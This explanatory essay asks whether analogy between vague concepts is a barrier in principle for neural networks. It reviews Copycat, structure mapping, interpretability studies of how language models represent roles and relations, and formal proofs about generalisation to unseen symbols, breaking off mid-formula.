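# Is Analogy Between Vague Concepts a Hard Limit for Neural Networks?

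## The claim and what would count as a barrier

An analogy applies a relation known from one case to another case with different parts. Someone who hears about a friend's delayed flight and lost suitcases and says "the same thing happened to me" is making an analogy, even if the airports, the times and the number of bags differ. Several psychologists and computer scientists consider this ability central to human thought. Some researchers also hold that neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and most other current AI, cannot fully acquire it. They conclude that networks will not reach general intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems in any field, as people do.

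Much of the research uses letter puzzles. If the string abc changes to abd, what does ijk become? Nearly everyone answers ijl. The change from abc to abd is the source, the familiar case that the analogy starts from, and ijk is the target, the new case. The relation that carries across is roughly "replace the rightmost letter by the next one in the alphabet". Other rules fit the example just as well. "Replace the rightmost letter by d" gives ijd, and "replace every c by d" leaves ijk unchanged. Mitchell (2001), in *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System*, lists these alternatives and observes that almost nobody prefers them.

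The same rule, applied literally to iijjkk, gives iijjkl, which ignores the doubled letters. Most people answer iijjll by stretching the concept "letter" to "group of letters". Mitchell calls this conceptual slippage and regards finding the right slippages as the essence of a good analogy.

The string xyz is harder, because z has no successor. Most people wrap around to xya. If the rules forbid that, they offer xyd, xyy or xy. But abc is at the beginning of the alphabet and xyz is at the end, so the two strings can also be seen as mirror images. "First" then slips to "last", "rightmost" to "leftmost" and "successor" to "predecessor", and the answer is wyz. Many people find this the most satisfying answer once they see it, whether or not they would have thought of it.

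### Some terms

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, which training sets. A language model is the kind of network underneath a chatbot. At each training step, it receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and produces a probability for every word in its vocabulary. A separate program then adjusts the weights to make the missing word more probable. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and images and ideas have embeddings too. Training moves the embeddings of words that appear together in texts slightly closer to one another (Somers, 2025, *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking*).

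Generalisation is success on cases that the training examples did not contain, and it can fail in unexpected ways. Mitchell's essay *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026) describes a word problem from a study at Apple. Oliver picks kiwis on three days, five of the kiwis are a bit smaller than average, and the question is how many he has. The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the answer. Yet all the models that Apple's researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse when problems included irrelevant remarks like this.

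A vague concept, such as "cup" or "harm", has clear cases and clear non-cases but no sharp line between them. Conceptual blending joins parts of two concepts into a third that has properties neither had alone. For example, "house" and "boat" give "houseboat", a home that can move from place to place.

### The argument

Laid out as premises, the case against neural networks is short:

1. General intelligence requires analogy between vague concepts, and the blending of such concepts into new ones.
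2. Neural networks cannot do this in full.
3. Neural networks therefore have a ceiling below general intelligence.

A safety corollary of this claim is that a system of separate modules, each with its own function and limited exchange with the others, would avoid the failures of a single fully general system.

The corollary does not follow from the premises. A safeguard module that checks a network's output for harm has to deal with the concept of harm, which is extremely vague. If the safeguard is itself a neural network, premise 2 counts against it too. Any advantage of the modular design must therefore come from something other than avoiding vague concepts.

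The main argument is valid, but much depends on what "cannot" means. It might mean a barrier in principle, which is a limit that no network of a given kind can pass, whatever its size, data or training. Only a proof, or something close to one, could establish such a barrier. Failed experiments could not, because a larger or differently trained network may succeed. A single genuine success refutes an impossibility claim, but only for that kind of system and task. For example, if a network turns iijjkk into iijjll, then such networks can stretch "letter" to cover "group of letters", but it is still an open question whether they can stretch "harm" to cover a kind of injury that nobody has met before.

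The scope of the impossibility claims also matters. Mitchell's essay quotes a much-repeated claim from 2022 by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence", however long it is trained. This would clearly be a barrier in principle, but the claim does not cover networks that also learn from images or from a robot's movements.

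A weaker reading is a resource barrier, which a network could pass only with an impractical amount of data or computation. The evidence for one would be measurements of how performance grows with data and computing power, showing that it levels off too early or that further gains would require more than anyone could supply. Somers cites an estimate that GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, took in trillions of words during training, whereas a child needs a few million to become fluent, a gap of something like a millionfold. This shows that the training is inefficient, but GPT-4 did become fluent, so the amount it needed was not impractical. To establish a barrier, one would have to show that analogy requires far more data or computation than fluency did.

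The weakest reading of the claim is that the neural networks tested so far fail at analogy between vague concepts. A careful test of named models can establish this as of a given date, but a later test could show that newer models succeed.

Successes need as much scrutiny as failures. Mitchell's essay gives two examples of results that looked better than they were. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones, which strongly suggests that the earlier problems were in its training data. A network that classified photographs of skin lesions with high accuracy relied partly on whether the picture contained a ruler, since rulers often appeared next to malignant lesions in the training images. A correct answer to an analogy puzzle therefore refutes premise 2 only if the network reached it by using the relation, rather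 than through memory or an incidental cue.

### Where the idea comes from

The psychologist Dedre Gentner has contributed most to the modern theory of analogy. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, treated a situation as a collection of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. Making an analogy means matching the objects of two situations so that their relations correspond, and discarding the attributes. The usual example is Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom with the solar system, in which "revolves around" carries over from planet and sun to electron and nucleus, but the sun's heat does not. Because two situations may share many relations, Gentner added the principle of systematicity, which gives relations in a system connected by higher-order relations such as "causes" precedence over isolated ones. Her rules depend only on the form of the descriptions, not their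 content. The core of the theory has held up, and Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, reports general agreement that people match similar relations and pair objects according to their roles.

In a 2021 Quanta Magazine interview, *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies*, Mitchell described a weakness of the first programs that used structure mapping. They started from sentences that a person had written in logical notation. The programs had no model of what "revolves around" meant, only a symbol for it, and they learned nothing. Whoever wrote the sentences had already decided what mattered about atoms and planets, which is arguably the hard part.

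Copycat, the program that Mitchell built with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, was an attempt at that hard part. It builds its own description of each letter-string puzzle as it solves it. A network of concepts, the Slipnet, holds the letters and notions such as "successor", "rightmost", "group" and "opposite". A concept becomes more active when the program finds an instance of it, spreads some of that activity to its neighbours and fades if nothing reinforces it. When "opposite" is active, the program can more easily slip from "successor" to "predecessor". Meanwhile, small pieces of code called codelets propose links, groups and correspondences among the letters in a shared work area, where rival proposals compete. A quantity called temperature measures how well the resulting structures fit together. It starts at 100, when the program's choices are close to random, and the choices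 become more deterministic as it falls.

Mitchell's main demonstration gives Copycat the change from abc to abd and has it change mrrjjj in the same way. The obvious answer is mrrkkk. A subtler answer is mrrjjjj, because the groups m, rr and jjj have lengths 1, 2 and 3, and if the lengths are what increase, rather than the letters, the last group should grow by one. To find this answer, the program has to treat the single m as a group of one, which is so unlikely at the outset that it happens only under pressure from the other groups. In 1,000 runs, Copycat answered mrrkkk 705 times and mrrjjjj 42 times. But the average final temperature, the program's own measure of how coherent its reading is, was 43 for mrrkkk and 21 for mrrjjjj, and a lower temperature means a more coherent reading.

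Copycat's world was small. Its concepts came from its programmers, and its rules assumed that exactly one letter of the source string changes. In 2001 Mitchell wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated such a system on realistic situations, and in 2021 she said that the project had lacked an answer to the question of scale. Still, Copycat was a computer program that stretched concepts under pressure from context, which makes it unlikely that any barrier applies to computers as such. In a 1995 book chapter, Hofstadter and Mitchell called Copycat somewhat similar in spirit to certain neural networks of the time, with important differences, and argued that it worked at the most useful level for studying fluid concepts for the moment.

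Hofstadter and Mitchell also used "analogy" more broadly than Gentner did. For them, recognising the letter A in an unfamiliar typeface is an analogy, since no single feature, not even the crossbar, appears in every A. Somers sums up Hofstadter's theory as the view that "seeing as" is the essence of thinking, as when someone sees a patch of colour as a car, or a meeting as a case of the emperor's new clothes.

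This breadth is a problem for the argument, which fails if it uses the wide sense of analogy in premise 1 and the narrow sense in premise 2. In the wide sense, premise 1 is close to true by definition, but premise 2 looks false, because neural networks are best at recognition. Mitchell granted in 2021 that they beat people at telling dog breeds apart. In the narrow sense, where a relation has to be carried over between domains that look nothing alike, premise 2 is a serious claim, but premise 1 needs its own support. The psychologist Keith Holyoak offers some in The MIT Press Reader's interview *Analogy and the Roots of Creative Intelligence*, where he says that people's scores on analogy tests are among the strongest correlates of their scores on other ability tests. This is good evidence about how human abilities are related, but much weaker evidence about what a machine would need.

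### Who holds it now

Roitblat (2025) comes close to the strong claim. He argues that current and foreseeable generative models cannot reach general intelligence, because people do most of the work for them by supplying well-structured problems, the architecture and the training data. He adds that available computational methods cannot solve some kinds of problem, including "insight problems". But his argument rests mainly on the models' dependence on people, and he limits his claims to "foreseeable" models and "available" methods, so he does not assert a barrier in principle. A blog essay, *Analogy, Grossman, Intelligence* (2026), is closer in subject but milder in tone. It places analogy between ordinary inference and full scientific creativity, and suggests that analogy may be the missing step.

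Hofstadter has changed his mind the most. In 2018, Somers recalls, he wrote that Google Translate and similar programs lacked understanding. In a 2023 interview, transcribed as *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had never seen a reason in principle why computers could not rival human intelligence, but he had thought it was hundreds of years away. He was astonished that anything like deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. (Chatbots do have a loop of a sort, since each word they produce becomes input for the next.) In 2025 he told Somers that the models do things "very much like thinking", in a somewhat alien way.

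Hofstadter still has some doubts about machine thinking. Marcus, in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, reprints a letter in which Hofstadter tells a correspondent that he finds no genuine thinking in chatbot-written passages about machine consciousness, only glib banter. The letter is about one genre of text and does not mention analogy, so it is hardly a retraction of what he told Somers.

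Mitchell's position has shifted less. She has changed her mind about how far data can take a network, but much less about whether the result resembles human understanding. In 2021 she said that networks "don't learn how to abstract". She gave the example of a network trained on millions of photographs of bridges, which might recognise a new bridge but would never get from there to bridging the gender gap. She did not think that more data would fix this. Chatbots now handle the phrase with ease, presumably because it appears often in their training data. In August 2026, on Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*, she said she "never would've dreamed" that training on human-made language and images could get this far. But in an essay two months earlier, she traced the models' uneven performance to what are arguably intrinsic limits. She also quoted Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who said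 in 2025 that these models generalise "dramatically worse than people".

Holyoak concedes the most on analogy itself. He says in the interview that language models already solve novel analogy problems at roughly the level of college students, and that superhuman machine intelligence is certainly possible. He suspects that machines face an insurmountable limit in art, but he attributes it to their lack of emotion and individuality. He has yet to see a machine recognize, unprompted, that a familiar case sheds light on a new problem and advances knowledge.

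People do not find that easy either. Holyoak and Mary Gick asked volunteers how to destroy a tumour with rays when rays strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to send several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Most people do not think of this straight away, but many more volunteers found it after reading a story about a general who splits his army into small groups and attacks a fortress from all sides.

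## How a network finds a relation and applies it to a new case

Before chatbots, the best-known evidence that neural networks could handle analogies came from arithmetic on word embeddings. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues computed king − man + woman using the embeddings of those three words, and reported that the result lay very close to the embedding of "queen". Subtracting "man" from "king" should leave the difference between the two, something like royalty, and adding "woman" applies that difference to a new case.

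Suppose each word's embedding has two numbers, the first for royalty and the second for gender. Let man be (1, 1), woman (1, 2), king (6, 1) and queen (6, 2). Then king − man + woman is (6 − 1 + 1, 1 − 1 + 2), or (6, 2), which is the embedding of "queen".

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers and don't fit this neatly. Suppose "queen" is at (7, 3) instead. The result is still (6, 2), but the nearest word is now "king", at a distance of 1, and "queen" is second at about 1.4, so the method alone would answer "king". The usual scoring procedure avoided this by removing the three input words from the possible answers, which left "queen" as the nearest remaining word.

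Much of the success also came from the closeness of words. A program could skip the arithmetic and answer with the word closest to "king", again leaving out the input words. If the only other words are "queen" and "apple", at (3, 8), it answers "queen" without using "man" or "woman". If "prince" is added at (5, 0), this shortcut gives "prince" instead. The word closest to (6, 2), the result of the arithmetic, is still "queen", so the question now tests the relation. Many questions in the standard tests could be answered by closeness alone, because a plural, for example, usually lies close to its singular. In 2016 the linguist Tal Linzen pointed out that the scores did not separate consistent differences between words from mere closeness, and proposed simple baselines for telling the two apart.

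A researcher chose the three words and the formula and did the subtraction outside the network, so even a perfect score would not have shown that the network could find a relation and apply it by itself. A language model has to do both when it completes an analogy in a prompt.

### Roles in place of words

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps an embedding for each token, and dozens of layers update these embeddings in turn. Within a layer, units called attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another. Each head computes how well the current token matches the earlier ones and copies most from the best matches. A head can match tokens on one property and copy a different one. For instance, it could match two tokens because they are identical and copy only the position of the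 earlier one.

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) argue that this is roughly what happens when a model solves a simple pattern puzzle. Each puzzle follows the rule ABA or ABB and uses random tokens, so associations between words don't help. One prompt gives "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest" as examples, followed by "ks ixe", and the right continuation is "ks". Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, got 95% of such puzzles right.

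The proposed mechanism has three stages. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the tokens within each example. In "iac ilege iac", the third token matches the first, so a head outputs something like "same as the first", which amounts to the variable A. Its output for "ptest yi ptest" is nearly the same, although the tokens differ.

In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads continue the pattern over these variables. Both finished examples end in A, so the unfinished one should too. Retrieval heads in later layers then find the token that fills the A role in the unfinished example and copy it to the output, which gives "ks". This step only works if the model has kept track of which token fills which role. Yang and colleagues assume the model adds a label for the role to the token's embedding, a mechanism that earlier research had found for linking people to their attributes.

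Researchers test this account mainly by patching, which means recording part of a network's activity on one prompt and pasting it into a run on another. Yang and colleagues built pairs of prompts in which the same token ends an example but plays a different role. For instance, "iac" is an A at the end of "iac ilege iac" and a B at the end of "ilege iac iac". Pasting a head's output from one prompt into the other should switch the model's answer from "ks" to "ixe" if the output stands for the role, and change nothing if it stands only for the token.

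They measured the switch with the raw scores that the model gives to possible next tokens:

effect = (score of "ixe" − score of "ks") after patching − (score of "ixe" − score of "ks") before patching

If "ks" leads by 3 points before the patch and "ixe" leads by 1 point after it, the effect is 1 − (−3) = 4. Role patches had an effect in early layers at the last token of each example, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt, where the answer has to appear. Patches that swapped the tokens but kept the rule had an effect in later layers, also at the end of the prompt. The three-stage account predicts this order.

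Patching shows only that the heads can change the answer. To test whether the model needs them, the team switched heads off, starting with those that had the largest effects. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off low-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to disable almost all of them to get the same drop. These tests used small sets of 20 prompts. The patching used only puzzles that the model had solved, so it explains the model's successes better than its failures.

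An extended version of the paper covers 13 models from four families and adds letter-string and verbal analogies. The evidence for the three stages was robust in three of the families but equivocal for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which also did badly on the puzzles and rarely had symbol abstraction heads. Even in Llama, the variables were not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head kept traces of the particular tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why a problem's content affects how well models reason about its form, an effect also found in people.

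### Training data that forces the issue

Nobody designed these heads, and if they depend on some peculiarity of transformers, other networks might still face a barrier. To find out where the heads come from, Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB puzzles. (Webb was also one of Yang's coauthors.) Their main measure is the flip rate, which is how often swapping the network's internal signal for "A" with its signal for "B" changes the answer to the one the other rule would give.

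The flip rate rose sharply with the variety of the training data. It was near 0% with 200 training examples and 100% with 100,000 or more. With two rules, it was 0% for a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5% for 100 tokens, and close to 100% for 500 or more. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, training on ten rules instead of two raised the flip rate from 5% to 95%.

One of Li and Webb's experiments shows that a network can score well without learning the relation. They gave some tokens a fixed role in training, so that a given token was always an A or always a B. When every token had a fixed role, the networks still scored near the maximum on ordinary test puzzles, but the flip rate fell from 98% to almost nothing because the networks had learned which tokens go where. When the roles were reversed at test time, networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed, while networks with larger vocabularies still got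 the answers right.

The architecture mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling variables, and the flip rate stayed at 90% or more. A plain network with no attention reached 100% in each of five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer. So networks of different designs can learn to represent roles, and a failure to learn this can come from the training data. The failure can also be temporary, since some networks with small vocabularies first solved the puzzles by a statistical shortcut and developed the role signal only after much longer training.

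The small networks reproduced only part of what Yang and colleagues had found. These networks had symbol abstraction heads but applied the rule in a different way, and Li and Webb don't know how the plain network represents roles. The puzzles also used new combinations of tokens seen in training. Mathematical proofs address the separate question of symbols that never occurred in training.

### Having the relation and failing to use it

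ABA and ABB patterns depend on sameness, which a network can detect from the prompt, but most word analogies depend on relations it must already know. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies prompts such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the answer is George Orwell. It also covers analogies between stories, but the word analogies make it easier to separate finding a relation from applying it.

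Lee and colleagues generated 50,000 analogies and filtered them for each of three open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They kept an analogy only if the model could complete both "The author of Persuasion is" and "The author of 1984 is", so that a wrong answer couldn't be due to a missing fact. They also removed analogies that the model solved without the first pair. For example, a model that completes "1984 is to" with "George Orwell" doesn't need the pair Persuasion and Jane Austen. From the rest, they took 500 analogies that the model got right and 500 that it got wrong.

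To find where the relevant information is stored, the researchers blocked the flow of information from one word at a time to the end of the prompt. Blocking "Persuasion" hardly mattered, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers did, which suggests that the relation between book and author is stored at the position of the author. When the model got an analogy wrong, blocking the word "as" also changed many answers.

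They then decoded what those positions held. They took the network's internal state at "Jane Austen" and inserted it into a different prompt, which lists pairs with their relations, such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of". If the inserted state contains the relation, the model continues the list with "author of". Facts about Austen and about 1984 were present whether or not the model had solved the analogy, but the relation was present much more often when it had.

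Failure to find the relation is only part of the problem. For three relations ("author of", "composer of" and "official language of"), the researchers took analogies that a model had got wrong and replaced the first pair with one from an analogy that it had got right. This corrected between 32% and 38% of the errors, depending on the model. For the remaining errors, they copied the internal state at the second word ("Jane Austen" in the example) to the position of "as", which corrected 26% to 38% of them. Together, the two steps corrected 50% to 62% of all the errors.

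Lee and colleagues conclude that applying a relation is often as much of a bottleneck for the models as encoding it. On their reading of the psychology, people have more trouble finding the relation and apply it fairly easily once they have it. The comparison is suggestive, but the second correction rate is a best case because the team tried hundreds of combinations of layers and reported the most successful. Luck may therefore account for some of the repairs. The models are also small and date from 2023 and 2024. Still, the experiment shows that a wrong answer to an analogy is poor evidence that the network lacks the relation, since in a fair number of cases the relation was in the network but didn't reach the place where it was needed.

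### "Opposite" survives translation, but "next" may not

If a network has a concept such as "opposite", one might expect the same internal signal whether the prompt is in English or French, and whether it asks for a word or offers four choices. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) defines this property as invariance. Let x be a prompt that illustrates a concept, and f(x) the network's representation. The representation is invariant if f(t(x)) = f(x) for every change t of language or format that preserves the concept.

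Function vectors were the obvious candidate, but they don't meet the definition because they vary with the question's format. Earlier researchers had obtained a function vector by adding up the outputs of the attention heads with the largest causal effect on a task. Inserting the function vector for antonyms while a model processes "fast:" can make it answer "slow". But function vectors for multiple-choice questions cluster together whatever the concept, and they are not very similar to the function vectors for the same concept in open questions.

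So the researchers instead compared each head's outputs across all pairs of prompts. They picked the heads whose pattern of similarities best matched an ideal pattern, in which prompts with the same concept are alike and all others are not. They called the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. In Llama 3.1, the concept vectors for "antonym" and "category" were nearly invariant, with an average similarity of 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions, where 1 would mean identical direction.

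The best heads matched the ideal pattern with a correlation of 0.75 for verbal concepts, but no head got above 0.16 for "next" and "previous". The larger Llama model still gave the right answer 98% of the time for familiar lists, such as Monday to Tuesday, and 62% of the time when it had to find the item just before or after a marker in a jumbled row. It seems to handle each kind of list differently. On letter strings, its accuracy with "next" fell from 35% with the normal alphabet to zero with a heavily shuffled one, although there were only 20 prompts for each alphabet.

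Copycat, by contrast, had one "successor" concept for every puzzle. But the concept-vector method finds only linear representations, which are directions in the network's space. Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge that a model might represent "next" in some other form. Their result also covers only two models from one family.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extended the work to seven relations, including cause and effect, synonyms and plurals, and to four models from two families. They did not retest "next" and "previous". They again found heads that carry the concept across formats, but most of these were not the heads that drive the answer. Between zero and four heads ranked in the top 20 of both kinds.

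In one example from the paper, the prompt mixed two tasks, giving opposites and translating into French, and ended with "salty". Without intervention, the model gave a 49% probability to the beginning of a French translation and 2% to "sweet". Adding a function vector for antonyms taken from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A function vector for the same relation taken from French prompts raised the probability of French words instead, and one from multiple-choice prompts mainly raised that of an opening bracket. Concept vectors from the three formats raised the probability of "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points. On average, though, concept vectors had weaker effects than function vectors when the source and test prompts had the same format.

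These findings complicate the three-stage account. Yang and colleagues compared their symbolic induction heads with known types of head. The correlation was only 0.13 with ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier copy of a token and predict whatever followed it, but 0.82 with the heads that produce function vectors. The researchers regard this second correlation as high enough to treat the two types as essentially the same heads. If they are right, the heads that continue the pattern in an ABA puzzle are of a kind that mixes the relation with the format of the prompt. Yang and colleagues tested for independence from particular tokens, which is a weaker property than independence from how a problem is presented.

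### Transfer by resemblance

So far the material for the analogy has been in the prompt, but a network can also transfer a property from one thing to another using facts that appeared separately in its training data. Suppose the training data contain "Chair is used for resting", "Sofa is used for resting" and "Sofa is classified as furniture". Will the network infer that a chair is furniture?

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, prove when this happens in a drastically simplified transformer with one attention layer followed by one linear layer. Each prompt has two tokens, a thing and a relation. The embeddings of different things start at right angles to each other, so the embeddings of "chair" and "sofa" have no similarity before training.

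The attention layer multiplies the embeddings of "chair" (a) and "sofa" (a′) by a matrix V, and the linear layer multiplies the results by a matrix W. If we ignore the relation token, the answer for "chair" depends on WVa and the answer for "sofa" on WVa′. Because both must produce the answer "resting", training pushes Va and Va′ in the same direction. Xu and colleagues prove that the cosine of the angle between them approaches 1 as the embeddings get longer. Va and Va′ are then almost the same vector, so when training adjusts W to turn Va′ into "furniture", W does the same to Va. The proof for training on all the facts together assumes that facts about shared properties occur more often than the others, although in practice equal numbers also work.

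The order of training matters too. If the network first learns what the two things have in common and then learns that a sofa is furniture, the transfer is perfect. If it learns that a chair is for resting and a sofa is furniture, and only afterwards that a sofa is also for resting, it masters all three facts and does no better than chance on the conclusion. The proof has a built-in reason for this, because V stays fixed in the second phase and can no longer bring the two vectors together. Experiments in which all the weights kept changing show that the effect is not just a product of that assumption:

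| Model | All facts together | Shared property first | Shared property completed last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, invented facts | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3-1B, facts in English | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, facts in English | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B, facts in English | 84% | 75% | 34% |

Each figure is the share of conclusions the model drew correctly. The models in the last three rows had already had ordinary training on text, and the wrong order hindered them but did not stop them completely.

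The same mathematics covers chains of two facts. A network that learns that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that Paris is in France does not automatically infer that the Eiffel Tower is in France, because it represents "Paris" differently as an answer and as a question. In the simplified model, the training data must also contain a fact of the form "Paris is Paris", which the paper calls an identity bridge. GPT-2 drew 99.7% of such conclusions after training with identity bridges and none without them. These limits hold for the model in the proof, but they depend on what the training data contain and when the model sees it, which anyone who controls the training can change.

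It is debatable whether this is analogy in Gentner's sense. The paper defines an analogy as the inference that things which share some properties probably share another, and notes that pairs of things could take the place of single things. Its proofs and main experiments, however, use single things that come to look alike because they share an attribute. Rutherford's atom and solar system share almost no attributes. Transfer by resemblance also provides no check on which properties should carry over. Xu and colleagues count a conclusion as a success whether or not it is true, and the conclusion in their illustration is that the pika, a small relative of the rabbit, has feathers.

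### Analogy, or a narrower skill?

There is a good case that some of this is analogy in the full sense. "Iac ilege iac" and "ks ixe ks" have no parts in common, and the model matches their tokens by role, as structure mapping requires. Memorization can't easily explain the match, because the tokens are random, and changing the signal for the role changes the answer as predicted. On this reading, the claim that networks "cannot" draw analogies is already false for at least one relation, sameness. The variables do contain traces of particular tokens, but this is a weak objection, because it would also imply that people don't reason by analogy.

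The argument that networks have only a narrower skill is based on how much the experiments give them. The prompt puts the source and the target side by side in the same layout, and only one relation matters. Lee and colleagues deliberately removed relations that allow several answers, such as "interested in". This was sensible for their purpose, but it also removed the need to choose between competing readings, which is what makes it hard to change xyz in the same way that abc was changed to abd. With only one relation available, Gentner's principle of systematicity doesn't come into play. Mitchell complained that in early structure-mapping programs, a person had already decided what mattered. A milder version of that complaint applies here, since the network builds its own representation of the relation, but from a prompt that contains little else.

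For vague concepts, the narrower reading fits the evidence better. Sameness is about as precise as a relation can be, and "author of" is nearly as precise. A network could have all the mechanisms described above and still go wrong when a concept has to stretch to fit the target, as "letter" does in iijjkk. The results for "next" make this a real possibility, because a model answered well on familiar lists even though the researchers found no shared representation.

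## What has been proved about the limits of learned analogy

Failed experiments cannot prove that a barrier exists in principle, so the case for one rests on arguments and proofs. Researchers have offered several, some decades older than chatbots, and most of the disagreement is about the assumptions behind them.

### Copying a digit that was always zero

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that people who can think one thought can also think closely related ones. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". This is easy to explain if thoughts, like sentences, consist of symbols in slots, because the same symbol can fill either slot. A network of simple units has no built-in slots, so it might handle one sentence and not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network without symbol structures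 fails to explain the human ability, while a network with them is only one way of building a symbol system.

This dilemma doesn't imply a hard limit. Even if a network merely implements a symbol system, it still has the ability in question. The heads that Yang and colleagues found in Llama may be an example of such an implementation. Lake and Baroni also reported in 2023 that suitable training can make an ordinary network combine words systematically.

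In 1998 the psychologist Gary Marcus made the criticism more precise. He argued that a network trained on a rule such as "copy the input" does not extend the rule to inputs outside its training space, the range of features that occurred in training.

Take a network with three input units and three output units, which has to copy strings of three binary digits. The training examples are 000, 010, 100 and 110, so the third input unit is never active. The third output is

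y₃ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

where the x's are the input digits, the w's are weights and b is a constant. After each example, training changes each weight by

Δwⱼ = η(t₃ − y₃)xⱼ

where t₃ is the correct third digit and η is a small step size. Since x₃ is always 0, w₃ never changes and keeps its random starting value, say 0.1. The other two weights and b shrink to 0, because the correct third digit is always 0. If the network then receives 011, its third output is 0.1, which rounds to 0, and it answers 010. Longer training on the same strings makes no difference. Extra layers don't solve the problem either, because the weights leading out of the inactive unit still never change.

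Most people would answer 011. But the training examples fit "copy the first two digits and write 0" just as well as "copy the string". The network has no built-in preference for copying, but a different design can provide one. If all three positions share a single weight w, so that yᵢ = wxᵢ, training on the first two digits brings w to 1, and the network then copies the third correctly. Such weight sharing is common. Image networks use the same weights at every location, and transformers apply the same matrices to every token.

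Marcus's argument therefore establishes a barrier in principle only for networks with separate weights for each input, and only for features absent from training. When weights are shared, the designer may have built in the rule and so deserve the credit for it, but this doesn't change what the network can do.

In *Representation and Computation in Cognitive Models*, Forbus, Liang and Rabkina (2017) argued more broadly that distributed representations, which encode everything as lists of numbers, cannot explain human cognition. They pointed out that the part of the Cyc knowledge base they used has over 118,000 attributes and 28,000 relations. Writing inputs directly in these terms would take at least hundreds of millions of features, and no compression method of the time could handle so many relations. Networks also had to be retrained from scratch to add new terms, and they processed nested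 statements step by step, which seemed too slow because people understand a one-sentence metaphor within 1.5 seconds.

Neural networks also needed orders of magnitude more data than infants to learn a grammar-like pattern. Seven-month-olds picked it up from 16 examples, each heard three times. On a test of judging whether statements such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA" are plausible, a program that kept the relations in symbolic form matched the best results with far fewer examples than competing programs.

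None of this is a proof, and Forbus and colleagues left open whether better distributed representations could overcome the problems. Some of the points are now out of date. Llama completed ABA patterns made of random tokens after two examples in a prompt, without retraining. It could do so only after training on far more text than any infant hears, so the objection about data still stands. But that objection shows only that the learning is inefficient, which falls short of the resource barrier defined earlier.

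### Symbols that never occurred in training

If a word never occurred in training, its input unit has never been active, like the third digit's in the copying example. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) proves when networks can and can't handle such words.

The proofs concern template tasks. A template is a string of ordinary tokens and wildcards, and replacing each wildcard with a token produces an example. Different wildcards need different tokens, none of which may already appear in the template. The template ααβST, where α and β are wildcards, therefore matches QQRST but not QQQST or QQSST. Each template has a label, and the network has to give the right label to strings made of unseen tokens.

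The simplest task has two templates, αα with the label +1 and αβ with the label −1. The training set might contain AA and BB with +1, and AB and BA with −1. The network should then output +1 for CC and −1 for CD.

Fully connected networks, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next, provably fail at this. The initial weights for C and D come from the same random distribution, and training on strings of A and B does nothing to distinguish C from D. The output averaged over random starts is therefore the same for CC and CD. Call this average a. If the correct labels are 1 for CC and −1 for CD, the expected squared errors are at least (a − 1)² and (a + 1)², and one of these is at least 1 whatever a is. In general, the expected squared error on some unseen string is at least a quarter of the squared difference between the two labels.

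The proof requires templates made only of wildcards. It holds for any number of training steps and for the usual training methods. A large enough fully connected network can approximate any function, so weights that solve the task exist, but training doesn't find them. This is a barrier in principle for one type of network, trained in the usual way. Li and Webb's plain network was not subject to this barrier because its test puzzles used tokens it had seen in training.

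A transformer has an advantage because its attention heads compare the tokens in a string with one another. One can write the comparison as a table with a 1 wherever two positions hold the same token and a 0 everywhere else:

| String | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| AA or CC | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| AB or CD | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The table depends only on the pattern, so whatever a transformer learns from the table for AA also applies to CC. A fully connected network effectively compares whole strings by counting the positions where they agree. For AA, that count is zero with both BB and BC, so the network can't use it to tell which of them has the same pattern as AA.

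For transformers, Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that the error on any matching string, seen or unseen, satisfies

|f̂(x) − f\*(z)| ≤ C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

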